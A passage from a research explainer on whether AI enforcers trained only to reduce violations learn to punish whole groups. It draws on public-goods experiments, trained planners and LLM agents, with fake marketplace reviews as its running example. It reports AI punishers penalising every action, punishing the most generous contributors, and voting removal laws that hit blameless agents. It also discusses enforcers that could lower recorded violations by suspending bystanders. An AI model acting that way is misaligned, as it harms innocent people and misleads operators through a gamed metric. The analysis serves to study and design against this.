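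Simulated sellers can react, but the enforcer will learn whatever works against those particular sellers. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), language models learned to set prices in a simulated market. Models trained against a rival playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, learned to be deterred, while models trained against a cheater learned to play tit-for-tat themselves. Prices and profits looked the same, and only testing how the models responded to price cuts revealed the difference. An enforcer trained against sellers who cheat regardless of penalties would learn nothing about deterrence.

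**The strength of the signal.** A program learns faster about actions with large, consistent effects. In the ten-account example, suspending all ten reduces the weekly count by one every time, while suspending the most likely offender reduces it by 0.4 on average. If the count also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of two, and the program already knows the average without suspensions, it needs about 16 group suspensions before the average effect is twice its standard error, but about 106 individual ones. A simulator that runs millions of trials largely removes this advantage, but an enforcer that learns from a few hundred real cases might settle on group suspensions before it has learned how well individual ones work.

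Information about individuals may also be missing altogether. EJP Blog's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* describes the Mind Game, an experimental task in which participants privately write down a number, see a random number, and receive money if they say the two match. If the chance of a match is one in six and 50 of 100 people claim one, about 17 should have matched and around 33 probably lied, but nobody can tell which ones. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, players similarly see a group's total output exactly but receive only unreliable signals about each member's contribution. An enforcer in either position could measure how a penalty changes the group's conduct without learning whether it had penalized the right person.

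An enforcer cannot learn the value of an action that isn't on its list, and it learns little about one it rarely tries. Rawat notes that these algorithms can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something is wrong. Meta's system tries actions whose effects are uncertain. When engineers added a new action on Facebook, the system's choices fluctuated until about day 31. Until then, there were more automated requests and less user activity. An operator who ended such a trial early might conclude that the action didn't work.

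In the marketplace, an investigation might take two weeks, and the first few might fail, while a group suspension lowers the next week's count of violations. If the enforcer then stops investigating, it gets no data on whether its investigations would improve with practice. Removing the command that suspends a whole address would not fix this, because the enforcer could still suspend each account there individually.

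### A checklist for designers

The conditions below follow from the models and calculations, not from measurements of how often trained enforcers penalize groups.

| What to check | Raises the risk of group penalties | Lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a wrongful penalty | Zero, or the same for a week as for a year | Above the break-even price for every available penalty |
| How the operator measures harm | Only as a total for the whole site | Separately for small groups as well |
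| Attribution | The evidence rarely distinguishes members of a group | The evidence usually identifies one person |
| Penalty cap | Too low for individual penalties to deter | High enough for individual penalties to deter |
| Observations | Other people's violations, directly or through a risk score | Conduct and evidence specific to the person |
| Actions | One command suspends a whole address, and none investigates | The enforcer can investigate, warn and check individuals |
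| Source of the violation count | Reports from people whom the penalty would also hit | Random checks or surveys that do not depend on those people |
| Time horizon | Ends before people can react | Long enough to include their reactions |
| People in the training environment | Fixed behavior, or cheating regardless of penalties | Realistic responses to penalties, including hiding violations |

A designer should first check how heavily the training objective penalizes suspending innocent accounts. If there is no penalty, suspending everyone scores best in the ten-account calculation unless attribution is perfect, and a longer time horizon gives the enforcer no reason to spare bystanders. If most members already comply, realistic sellers and a long horizon can even help the enforcer discover a group threat that deters violations.

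## What trained planners and AI agents have done with the power to punish

Several research groups have trained AI systems that can penalize people or other AI systems, and others have let language models punish without training them for it. None of these experiments rewarded an enforcer only for keeping violations low. They vary other things a designer has to check, such as what the punisher can see and how long people have to react. In one experiment, the punishers ended up penalizing every action.

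### Brief exclusions from a shared pool

The best evidence comes from a game with human players. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to divide a common pool among four people. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units and never recovers if it reaches zero. Each round, the planner offers every player a share, which can be zero, and the players decide how much to return. Returned units grow by 40% and go back into the pool. A player earns most in the short run by keeping everything, but the pool lasts only if the players together return about 71% of what they receive.

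The planner's reward was the players' total surplus, meaning everything the four of them kept over all rounds. Its inputs were the size of the pool, the previous round's offers and each player's previous contribution, and it had a memory of earlier rounds. It could therefore identify what each player had contributed without error or expense. Its only penalty was a small or zero offer, which it could set separately for each player.

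Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games between people, trained neural networks to imitate the players, and trained the planner on these imitations. Then 40 new groups of people played 40 rounds with the trained planner, and 120 other groups each played under one of three fixed rules. The rules were equal shares for everyone, shares in proportion to each player's last contribution, and an even mix of the two.

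| Who divided the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | 60% | None |
| Trained planner | 65% | Most of those that lasted |

Players' total surplus under the planner was about 150% higher than under proportional shares, the best of the fixed rules. The surplus was also more evenly spread. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the planner and just under 0.4 under proportional shares.

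Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing ever again. The trained planner also excluded players often, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then made them a more generous offer, which seemed to draw them back in. The planner was probably lenient because an excluded player earns and returns nothing, so a long exclusion lowers the total it was trained to raise. An enforcer scored only on fake reviews would not have this reason to be lenient.

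Equal sharing never singles anybody out, but everybody bears the loss when one player keeps too much. Suppose each of the four players receives 50 units. If all of them return 36, the pool refills. If one keeps all 50 and the others return 36 each, the pool drops to about 151, and everybody's next share falls to about 38. The player who kept everything gains 36 and loses 12, while the other three lose 12 each and gain nothing. This is in effect a weak group penalty, since the offender still gains more than they lose. In the experiment, contributions usually collapsed quickly, and the pool ran out for all four players. A much harsher shared loss might have deterred people, but the experiment did not include one, so the collapse is not evidence against every group penalty.

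Even with perfect information about individuals, the planner's penalties depended partly on the group. In a check with simulated players, Koster and colleagues gave the planner false information about the size of the pool. The planner punished more when the pool appeared low and shared more equally when it appeared full. Because the real pool depends on what all four players return, someone who contributed little could expect harsher treatment if the others had too. This alone does not make the exclusions collective punishment, since a low contribution is evidence about the person who made it. An auditor would need to check whether players who had contributed their part also lost their share when the pool was low.

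Koster and colleagues also turned what they had learned about the planner into a rule that people can read. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to contributions, with

w = (R/200)²²

where R is the size of the pool. A full pool is shared equally. At 190 units, the rule divides about 32% equally, and at 180 units only about 10%. In a second experiment with people, this rule produced about as much surplus as the planner. In a third, a retrained planner earned somewhat more, but players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and they preferred to play with it again. For this game, at least, an operator could have used the trained planner to find a good rule and then deployed the rule instead.

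### Penalties that leave people unable to comply

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, moved a similar game to large networks. Each simulated person had a local pool and decided whether to contribute to it and to the neighbors' pools, using a rule based on how much different choices had earned. The researchers wanted a planner that would sustain cooperation and keep resources from running out. It could use people's resources and connections to decide how to divide each pool, but it could not fine or remove anyone.

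Equal shares drove cooperation to nearly zero. Proportional shares kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few people had very many connections, the trained planner brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The people were simulated and followed a fixed formula, so the result is weaker evidence about human behavior than the four-player experiment.

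In the network game, a penalty can turn a willing contributor into a violator. A person with three neighbors must contribute at least four units, one for each pool, so a penalty that leaves them with less than that prevents them from contributing at all. Similarly, people in the four-player game had to return zero if they were offered less than one unit. A marketplace could have the same problem if an honest seller came back from a suspension with no recent reviews and was then more tempted to buy fake ones.

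Oin and colleagues condensed their planner into a rule based on how many connections each person has. It protects people with few connections from running out of resources, rewards the contributions of people with a moderate number, and redistributes resources away from people with the most connections. The rule can treat two people differently for the same behavior because one has more connections. This is closer to profiling than to collective punishment, but an operator who copied the rule would still have to justify it.

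### Judging a policy before people have adapted

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to set income tax for 100 simulated workers played by other language models. The planner's reward was the workers' total utility, weighted toward low earners. The planner received the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent results and the best policies so far, but no data on any individual's conduct. It could raise or lower the rates in seven tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points a year. It could not punish anyone, so the study is relevant here mainly for its findings about timing.

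A simulated tax year lasted a fixed number of steps, during which workers adjusted their hours. The planner reached 62.3% of the best achievable welfare with eight steps a year, 84.9% with 64, and 90% with 128. Doubling the year again brought no improvement. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after each tax change, so a planner with an eight-step year was learning from workers who were still reacting to its earlier decisions.

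The runs with eight-step tax years lasted 310 steps, compared with 6,000 for the runs with 128-step years. But the planner still had about 39 tax years, compared with about 47 in the longer runs, so a lack of attempts probably explains little of the gap. An enforcer that changes its policy every week based on that week's violations is in a similar position to the planner with eight-step years.

Human players also seem to need time to adapt. In a fourth experiment by Koster and colleagues, 80 groups each played three games in a row. Surplus rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but fell under proportional shares, so a comparison that ended after one game would have understated the planner's advantage.

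### Punishers that chose the wrong targets

In early work on learned punishment, the simulation marked guilty agents for the others to see. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, built a game in which agents collect berries, some of them forbidden. An agent that eats a forbidden berry appears to the others in a different color, and they can then hit it with a punishing beam. Every agent tries to maximize its own points. The punisher gains 15 points for hitting a guilty agent and loses 20 for hitting an innocent one, while the target loses 35 either way. Punishing therefore gains points on average only if the probability that the target is guilty is above 20/35, or 57%. Köster and colleagues regarded the penalty for errors as a check on indiscriminate punishment.

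More recent agents have had to learn what deserves punishment. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* by Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), each agent tries to maximize its own reward and sees only its surroundings. It trains a detector to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most. It then fines harmful actions in proportion to their severity, and punishes less often if earlier fines did not reduce those actions. In one version of the game, agents imposed the full fine on those who contributed nothing and 70 to 79% of it on partial contributors, and did not fine full contributors.

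These penalties worked well only with a good detector. In a game where agents must clear snow together, the group scored about 120 points with the trained detector and 32 with an untrained one. In a game where they must hunt together, the scores were 19 and almost zero. An operator who lets an enforcer impose strong penalties before it can tell harmful from harmless conduct risks a similar failure.

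Among these studies, the closest thing to blanket punishment came from CNM, a comparison method that gives agents a bonus for punishing. Tang and colleagues tested it in a game where two agents collect coins, and an agent loses two points when the other takes a coin of its color. Both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Judged only by the number of wrongly taken coins, they would presumably have scored very well. But the bonus rewarded punishing rather than preventing violations, so this is not a case of an enforcer drifting into blanket punishment by minimizing violations. LPOLA, a 2021 method with a similar bonus, did worse in the snow game than ordinary learning agents that could punish but received no bonus for it.

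Language models can choose the wrong targets even when they are shown exactly what each player did. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play in groups of four. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot, which returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. The agents then saw everyone's contribution and could spend one token to take three from another member. The prompt contained no instruction to reduce free riding or reward generosity.

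| Model size (parameters) | Change in punishment for each extra token contributed | Change in final contribution when punishment is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +0.07 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | +0.62 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | +0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | +0.41 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.51 |

At three of the six model sizes, members who gave more received clearly more punishment. Only the largest model mainly punished members who gave little. The option to punish lowered final contributions at every size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments Teo uses for comparison. Retaliation does not explain the pattern, because the punishment an agent received hardly predicted how much it handed out in the next round.

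Teo treats the targeting result as secondary because it changed direction with model size and varied with the wording of the prompt. The program that read the models' answers also recorded unreadable ones as zero punishment. The models are small by current standards, so the results are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. They do show that good attribution is not enough. The punishment depended on each member's own contribution, so it was not collective, but it penalized the members who had contributed the most.

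### Laws that AI agents wrote for themselves

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let language models write their own penalties. In the simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needs seven fish per round to survive. They propose laws as short computer programs, see a preview of the effects and vote. Laws can use each agent's catch history, and can limit catches, take back the excess from anyone over the limit, move savings between agents, or remove an agent from the game. Nobody trained the agents for this task or scored them on violations. When fish were plentiful, everyone avoided starvation in 75% of runs if the agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% if they could not.

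In the main runs, the agents passed 531 of 2,171 proposed laws. Of these, 358 were catch limits, 150 were welfare measures, and only 13 could remove a member. Rehm classified laws by what they do and not by whether they penalize one agent for another's conduct, so the study gives no rate for group penalties. None of its printed examples punishes an agent because a neighbor broke a rule. The removal laws select agents based on their time in the game, their position in a list, or their failure to catch enough fish.

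These laws can still harm agents who did nothing wrong. One law removes the newest members when the stock of fish falls below 60% of the lake's capacity. If the other agents overfish, a new member who took only seven fish per round can lose its place. Under the counterfactual test, this comes close to collective punishment, although the agents presented it as a way to ration fish. In the harshest version of the game, the lake cannot feed five agents however carefully they fish, so some removals would have been hard to avoid.

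Another law removes any agent whose catch and savings together fall below seven. Rehm put this law to repeated votes in a situation where one agent had caught five fish and the others seven each, so the law would remove the agent that had taken the least from the lake. When the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent, 8.3% of votes were in favor. When the removal would happen only if the stock fell further, and the preview named nobody, 54.7% were in favor. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

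A follow-up tested the delay and the missing name separately. Approval was 15% for an immediate removal without a name and 33% for a deferred removal with one, so both changes made the law more acceptable. A marketplace rule that closes all accounts at an address after three violations also delays the punishment and names no one. Managers might be less willing to approve it if they had to read the names of the sellers it would affect today, though Rehm tested only language models.

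In a separate set of votes, Rehm told some agents that removal required a documented violation by the affected agent, public evidence and a prior warning. The agent facing removal had committed no violation, so any vote to remove it broke this rule. The rule lowered approval for removal from 50% to 22.5%, while a warning that the removed agent would not survive long lowered it only to 39.6%. Because some votes still broke the rule, an operator who wants it to hold should program the system to reject penalties that lack the required evidence.

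The agents also proposed fewer removals when they had another way to solve the problem. Removal laws made up 23% of proposals in the harshest version and 6% when the group started with 100 units in a shared treasury. With the treasury, all five agents survived to the end in 10 of 40 runs.

### An experiment that would test for drift

A direct test would train an enforcer only to reduce violations and let it choose between individual and group penalties. In the simplest version, ten sellers share each address. At half of the addresses, one seller posts a batch of fake reviews every week unless suspended. The enforcer sees which addresses had a violation in the first week and, for each of these, one suspect identified from a device log. It then decides whom to suspend for the second week. Before training, every enforcer should suspend only the suspect, so that any later group penalties must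 come from training.

The experiment should vary the price of a wrongful suspension and the accuracy of the log. The ten-account calculation predicts what a well-trained enforcer will do at an address with a violation:

| Price of a wrongful suspension, in violations | Log is right 40% of the time | Log is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suspends all ten | Suspends all ten |
| 0.05 | Suspends all ten | Suspends the suspect |
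| 0.50 | Suspends the suspect | Suspends the suspect |

The middle row is the most useful check because the same price should lead to opposite policies depending on the quality of the evidence. An enforcer that suspended whole addresses in both columns would be harsher than its objective requires.

In a second version, all ten sellers can post fake reviews, learn from penalties, and choose whether to report one another. The enforcer can also investigate, which takes two weeks. This version is more informative because the result with fixed sellers can almost be calculated in advance. Each run should last at least 26 simulated weeks, with some enforcers scored over the whole run and others over four weeks at a time. Another group of enforcers should receive the kind of reward Koster and colleagues used, here honest sellers' total earnings minus the damage from fake reviews. If these enforcers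 suspend sellers briefly and individually while the violation-minimizing ones suspend every seller at an address, the difference in objectives is the likely cause.

The main measure applies the counterfactual test for collective punishment. At regular points in training, the experimenter freezes the enforcer, picks an honest seller whom the log does not name, and runs the same week twice, once with a neighbor posting fake reviews and once without. D is the difference in that seller's chance of suspension between the two runs. It is zero for the starting policy and 100 percentage points for an enforcer that suspends every seller at an address after any violation there and suspends no one otherwise.

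An enforcer that suspended everybody every week would also have a D of zero, because the neighbor's conduct would make no difference. The experimenter should therefore report the share of honest sellers under suspension along with D, and should count actual and recorded violations separately to reveal any concealment.

With 20 training runs per condition, a reasonable standard for drift, fixed in advance, would be that D rises by at least 10 percentage points in 15 or more runs with a penalty of zero in the objective, but in no more than five runs with a penalty of 0.5. Both conditions are needed because a rise in both could come from the training method rather than the objective. If D stayed near zero with no penalty, even though the enforcer had often tried suspending whole addresses, that would be real evidence against the concern, at least for this kind of training.

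## Whether people comply when the whole group is punished

With real people, an enforcer trained to minimize violations will keep using group penalties only if they reduce violations. Economists and psychologists have tested how people respond to group penalties, mostly in public goods games played for money. Each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally among everyone. A player earns the most by keeping the money, but all of them do better if everyone contributes than if no one does. The penalties in these experiments are mostly fines, which don't exclude anyone from taking part. An enforcer that suspends people could therefore reduce violations even where a group fine would fail, because people can't commit violations while suspended.

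### Fining everyone or only the offender

*Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) compared fining only the player who contributed too little with fining the whole group. 108 Columbia University students played in fixed groups of three for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could put some in a shared pot, where every token paid half a token to each member. A computer checked each group's contributions in about a third of rounds. If anybody had put in 10 tokens or fewer, it took 7 tokens either from that player or from all three members, depending on the condition. Some groups also had peer punishment, which let a player spend 1 token to take 2 from another member.

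| | Fine on the offender | Fine on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without peer punishment | 8.20 tokens | 8.06 tokens |
| Average contribution with peer punishment | 11.35 tokens | 10.03 tokens |
| Contributions below the required level, without peer punishment | 47% | 51% |
| Contributions below the required level, with peer punishment | 31% | 36% |

Chapkovski concludes that group fines are ineffective, and worse than individual fines when players can punish one another. The evidence that they are worse is fairly weak. The statistical test appears to treat all of a player's decisions as independent, although group members react to one another and only nine or ten groups played in each of the two conditions. In a regression that allows for differences between players, group fines lower contributions by 0.7 tokens with a standard error of 1.2, so the true effect could easily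 be zero. Every group faced some kind of fine, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether a group fine is better than none.

Neither fine was large enough to deter a selfish player. Contributing the required 11 tokens instead of nothing cost a player 5.5 tokens, while the expected individual fine was only about 2.3. The group fine was an even weaker threat, because a player's own violation made a difference only if both other members had complied. Without peer punishment, about half of all contributions fell short, so both others complied roughly a quarter of the time, and a violation added only about 0.6 tokens to the expected fine. Yet contributions were almost the same under both fines. Players may have disliked getting others fined, or neither fine may have affected them much.

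Advocates of group liability expect it to make members police one another. The doctoral thesis *Collective sanctions* (Chapkovskii, 2018) includes a test in which players could take money from a charity and then punish others who had done the same. Group sanctions led to significantly more peer punishment, but players took money just as often.

Sharing liability worked better when the second person had a say in the violation. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, Wu and Bayer (2025) paired each contestant with a manager, as in sports where a coach may encourage doping. Their main experiment had 248 participants in Adelaide. Two teams competed for a prize of 90 points in each of 20 rounds, and each manager received a third of their team's winnings. Both members chose whether the team should cheat, and the computer carried out one of the two choices at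 random. Cheating doubled the effect of the contestant's effort and had a 25% chance of being caught. The experiment compared making the contestant pay the whole fine with making the manager pay a third of it.

| Fine | Who pays | Contestants choosing to cheat | Managers choosing to cheat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 points | Contestant | 42% | 80% | 61% |
| 65 points | Both | 50% | 56% | 53% |
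| 55 points | Contestant | 45% | 80% | 62% |
| 55 points | Both | 62% | 62% | 62% |

With the higher fine, the gap in overall cheating widened to 10.9 percentage points in the last ten rounds, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. With the lower fine, theory predicted that joint liability would increase cheating. In the model, cheating earns a manager an extra 5 points, while a third of the expected fine is 5.4 points with the higher fine and 4.6 with the lower. Managers should therefore have stopped cheating only under the higher fine, but they cheated much less under both. They seem to have cared about being liable at all, not only about the amount.

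Contestants cheated more under joint liability, presumably because they paid only two thirds of the fine. An enforcer that divides a fixed fine among a group also weakens the threat to the offender, but one that suspends everyone does not. Each manager had an even chance of deciding what the team did, so the managers were more like an agency owner who can stop an employee from posting fake reviews than a bystander like the lamp seller in the warehouse.

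### A penalty that members adopt beforehand

The best results for group penalties come from an experiment in which players could hardly tell who was contributing. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, Duell and colleagues had 316 people play 50 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, players received 20 points to contribute or keep. A contribution gave every member 10 points, so a player earned 10 more by keeping the points than by contributing them. Players learned the group's exact total, but the signals they received about each other member's choice were right only 60% of the time.

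The group penalty took 20 points from every member. In one version, players decided whether to impose it after seeing the total contributed. In the other, they voted before contributing on a rule that would impose it automatically unless all four contributed. Each time, the computer carried out the choice of one randomly selected member. Other groups could penalize individuals, either after contributions were made or under a plan they had announced beforehand.

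| Penalty | Players contributing in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| On individuals, decided afterwards | 29% |
| On individuals, fixed beforehand | 50% |
| On the group, decided afterwards | 30% |
| On the group, fixed beforehand | 62% or 66% (the paper's calculations differ) |

The group penalty raised contributions only when members could commit to it in advance. It did better than individual penalties fixed in advance, but that difference could be due to chance. Individual penalties worked poorly because the signals were noisy. Even if all three other members took 15 points from a player after every bad signal, keeping the money would raise the player's expected penalty by only 3 × 15 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 9 points, less than the 10 points gained by keeping it. In further sessions with more accurate signals, Duell and colleagues found that individual penalties solved the problem.

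Groups that voted for the rule may already have been more cooperative. But the computer chose whose vote counted, so one can compare groups that had equal support for the rule but differed in whether they got it.

| Members in favor | Contributing without the rule | Contributing with the rule | Average earnings without the rule | Average earnings with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 44% | 55% | 37.8 points | 33.8 points |
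| 2 of 4 | 43% | 76% | 34.6 points | 35.1 points |
| 3 of 4 | 56% | 92% | 40.6 points | 44.4 points |

When only one member voted for the rule, it applied to three people who had voted against it. The gain in contributions was small enough to be due to chance, and average earnings were lower because the group often paid the penalty. This fits the tipping point calculated earlier. Under the rule, a selfish player does better by contributing only if there is a more than even chance that all three others will contribute, which requires each of them to do so about 79% of the time.

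Duell and colleagues contrast these results with an experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), who imposed a similar group penalty on players and saw contributions decline over time. But Duell and colleagues did not test an automatic penalty imposed from outside, and they say their design cannot separate the effect of players binding themselves from the effect of knowing the penalty in advance. An operator who published a group penalty without asking for consent might therefore get part of the benefit, or very little of it.

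### What compliant members do after a penalty

A group penalty can also make people who were complying do less. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, recruited 396 students in Germany to play in groups of nine. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the group raised €180, an average of €2 per player per round, everyone kept their remaining money. If the group raised less, they had a 90% chance of losing that money.

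In 12 of the groups, players belonged to subgroups of three that could vote to penalize other subgroups. A penalty cost each member of the subgroup that imposed it €0.50 and each member of the penalized subgroup €2. Ten other groups had subgroups but no penalties. The subgroups that could impose penalties did so about nine times per game, but total contributions were no higher than in the groups without penalties.

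When one member's failure to contribute led to a penalty, the other two had usually paid their fair share of €2. In the rounds after the penalty, these fair players gave an average of €1.97. Comparable players in the groups without penalties, whose subgroup also included someone who had just given nothing, gave an average of €2.37. Penalties came out of a separate fund of €15 per player, so they did not reduce the money fair players had available to contribute. According to Milinski and Marotzke, the fair players' reduced generosity canceled out the extra money from free riders.

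A count of violations would have missed this loss. Over ten rounds, players gave nothing an average of 2.0 times in groups with penalties and 2.4 times in groups without. That difference could be chance, but an enforcer that counted only zero contributions might score it as a success. Contributions of €4 were significantly rarer in groups with penalties, at about 1.9 per player instead of 2.4. On the marketplace, honest sellers might similarly stop helping new sellers or reporting suspicious accounts. Neither change would raise the number of recorded fake reviews, and less reporting would lower it.

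Rewards for subgroups worked better. In 12 more groups, players earned up to €8 extra if their subgroup came close to raising €60, and these groups raised significantly more than €180 on average. The comparison groups had neither rewards nor subgroups, so some of the improvement may have come from dividing the players.

Players may have reduced their effort because they thought the group fine was unfair, but the evidence is indirect. Most players in Chapkovski's survey called group fines unfair, and those who rated their own rule as fairer had contributed more. However, they gave these ratings after the game, when losing money could have affected their opinion. With peer punishment, women contributed 8.1 tokens under the group fine and 12.0 under the individual fine, while men contributed 14.7 and 10.0. Women also rated the group fine as less fair than men did. Chapkovski had not set out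 to study this difference, and only 57 people played in those two conditions, so it may not appear in a larger study.

People may also comply with a penalty they consider unfair. Chapkovski describes an experiment by Fatas and colleagues (2010) in which a randomly chosen member received no share of the common pot if the group fell short of a target. Players found the penalty unfair, but it raised contributions significantly. The chance of exclusion grew with the number of violators, so players who offended raised their own risk even if others were offending too.

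### Fines and taxes on total pollution

Other experiments test group penalties on polluters when the regulator can measure only total pollution, as in Segerson's theory. They compare fines on all polluters, fines on one picked at random, and taxes like Segerson's.

Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, tested collective and random fines in Costa Rica with 16 pairs of coffee-mill managers and 37 pairs of students. Each player could cut pollution by up to three units, with each unit costing more than the last, and both received a subsidy for the pair's total reduction. If the pair cut fewer than the ideal four units, two each, it owed a fine of 34 points. Under the collective rule, the two players split the fine. Under the random rule, one of them paid all of it and lost the subsidy to the other. The expected fine was the same, so players indifferent to risk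 should have behaved alike under both rules.

The students behaved much alike under both rules. Those who played the collective rule first reached the ideal outcome in 35% of rounds, compared with 36% for those who started with the random rule. Among students who had already practiced with the other rule, the rates were 59% for the collective fine and 47% for the random one. The article's formal test of the games played first compares two identical columns of figures, evidently a copying error, but these rates support its conclusion that the order of play mattered more than the type of fine. The managers always played the collective rule first, and their rate rose from 25% to 60%. Every manager who paid a random fine cut pollution more in later rounds, but only about half of the fined students did.

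Pairs are very easy to coordinate, because each player can work out from the payoffs what the other did. In another experiment, reported in *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* (Camacho Cuena and Requate, 2004), neither collective nor random fines led players to cut pollution efficiently, and practice widened the shortfall instead of narrowing it. Random fines worked better than collective ones for people who disliked risk, as Miceli and Segerson's theory would suggest. A tax on pollution above the target, combined with a subsidy for pollution below it, led players to the efficient choice more often than either fine did. *Schemes to Regulate Non-Point Water Pollution*, which compares several such experiments, also concludes that both fines fall short of the target and perform worse over time.

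These results fit the theory that a fixed group penalty stops deterring members who expect others to offend, while a tax still deters them. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) found in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* that two taxes on total pollution brought it close to the ideal level even when players could not talk to one another. Changing the level at which the tax began did not affect average pollution.

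Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005) are more positive about group fines. In *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, they found such fines fairly efficient, reliable and better than no regulation. A pure tax on total pollution did better still, but a combined tax and subsidy left players worse off than no regulation. The pollution also harmed the players themselves, which gave them another reason to reduce it. Sellers who lose customers to a competitor's fake reviews are in a similar position, unlike those who gain from a neighbor's fake reviews.

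*Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006) reports that fixed fines work better when group members can talk. Talking also helped with a lighter version of the tax, which divides the usual rate by the number of firms and so works only if they cooperate. In *Nonpoint source pollution*, an experiment on this lighter tax, players reduced pollution more when communication was free than when they had to pay to communicate.

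### Stating the limit without a penalty

People also learn from a group penalty what behavior is expected of them. To separate this effect from that of the threat, Xiao, Lilleholt and colleagues (*The Promises and Perils of Collective Punishment*, presented in 2026) had 1,556 people play an online version of the Mind Game, in which nobody can tell which players lied.

In an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, some players faced no penalty, while others knew that everyone would lose money if dishonesty in the group passed a threshold. The loss was too small to outweigh what a player could gain by lying. A third set faced no penalty but was told that the group should tolerate no more dishonesty than that threshold. The group penalty reduced lying, and the message without a penalty reduced it even more, though the conference abstract gives no effect sizes. Both the penalty and the message made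 players consider lying less acceptable and expect less of it from others. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the penalty partly undermined its own message by leading people to calculate whether lying would pay. A stronger penalty might have made lying unprofitable, so the result applies only to weak penalties. An automated enforcer with no way to send such a message would be trained as if the penalty had caused the whole improvement.

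### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who decided on the group penalty | How members could influence one another | How well the punisher could identify offenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapkovski | The experimenter | Peer punishment, in some groups | Perfectly, after a check | No better than an individual fine |
| Duell and colleagues | One member, before contributing | Through their votes | Poorly | Much higher contributions |
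| Milinski and Marotzke | Other subgroups, afterwards | Only by example | Only by subgroup | No change in the total |
| Wu and Bayer | The experimenter | Both could decide for the team | Perfectly, if caught | Less cheating with the higher fine |
| Xiao and colleagues | The experimenter | Hardly at all | Not at all | Less lying, but a message did better |

The size of the penalty may matter as much as any factor in the table. In Duell and colleagues' game, a player gained 10 points by breaking the rule and could face a certain loss of 20. Chapkovski's players could gain 5.5 tokens by contributing nothing and faced an expected fine of at most 2.3. An enforcer that tried only mild group penalties might wrongly learn that group penalties never deter violations, and one with a low penalty cap might be unable to test whether larger penalties do.

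People who vote for a group penalty tend to cooperate more even without it. In Duell and colleagues' experiment, 81% of players contributed when the rule was in force and 43% when it was not, a gap of 38 percentage points. Among groups with only one member in favor, the gap was 11 points. If a marketplace trained its enforcer on results from volunteers, the enforcer could easily overestimate how well group penalties would work when imposed on everyone else.

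**Influence within the group.** Group penalties work better when members can agree on what to do or directly prevent a violation. In Chapkovski's charity experiment, more punishment of members by each other did not have the same effect. If an enforcer's inputs distinguish close groups from strangers, it could learn to penalize families and small firms, because they respond, but not unrelated sellers who share an address. That would reduce useless penalties, but the family members who lost their accounts might be just as innocent as the strangers.

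Chapkovski's computer identified every offender in a group that it checked, so fining the others had no advantage. When signals were right only 60% of the time, individual penalties fell on many contributors and deterred too few free riders. An enforcer trained on similarly poor evidence might learn to use group penalties because they reduce violations more. Better evidence could change that choice even if the objective stayed the same.

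**Fairness.** If an enforcer is scored on violations, unfair punishment worsens its score only when people respond by breaking more rules. If they respond by giving no more than their share, as Milinski and Marotzke's fair players did, the score doesn't change. To account for such reactions, a designer would also have to measure something other than violations, such as how much honest sellers continue to sell, report and help.

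Short tests can also make group penalties look more effective than they are. When two subgroups in the climate game penalized a third, the third subgroup's contributions rose significantly in the next round, but penalties in the first half of the game had no detectable effect on the second half. Some of the immediate rise would probably have happened anyway, because subgroups tended to be penalized after unusually bad rounds. Similarly, if a marketplace's enforcer suspends whole addresses only after a spike in fake reviews, violations would often fall the following week even without a suspension. The operator needs to leave some comparable addresses unsuspended to measure how much of the fall the penalty caused.

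## What agencies and companies have done under pressure to cut violations

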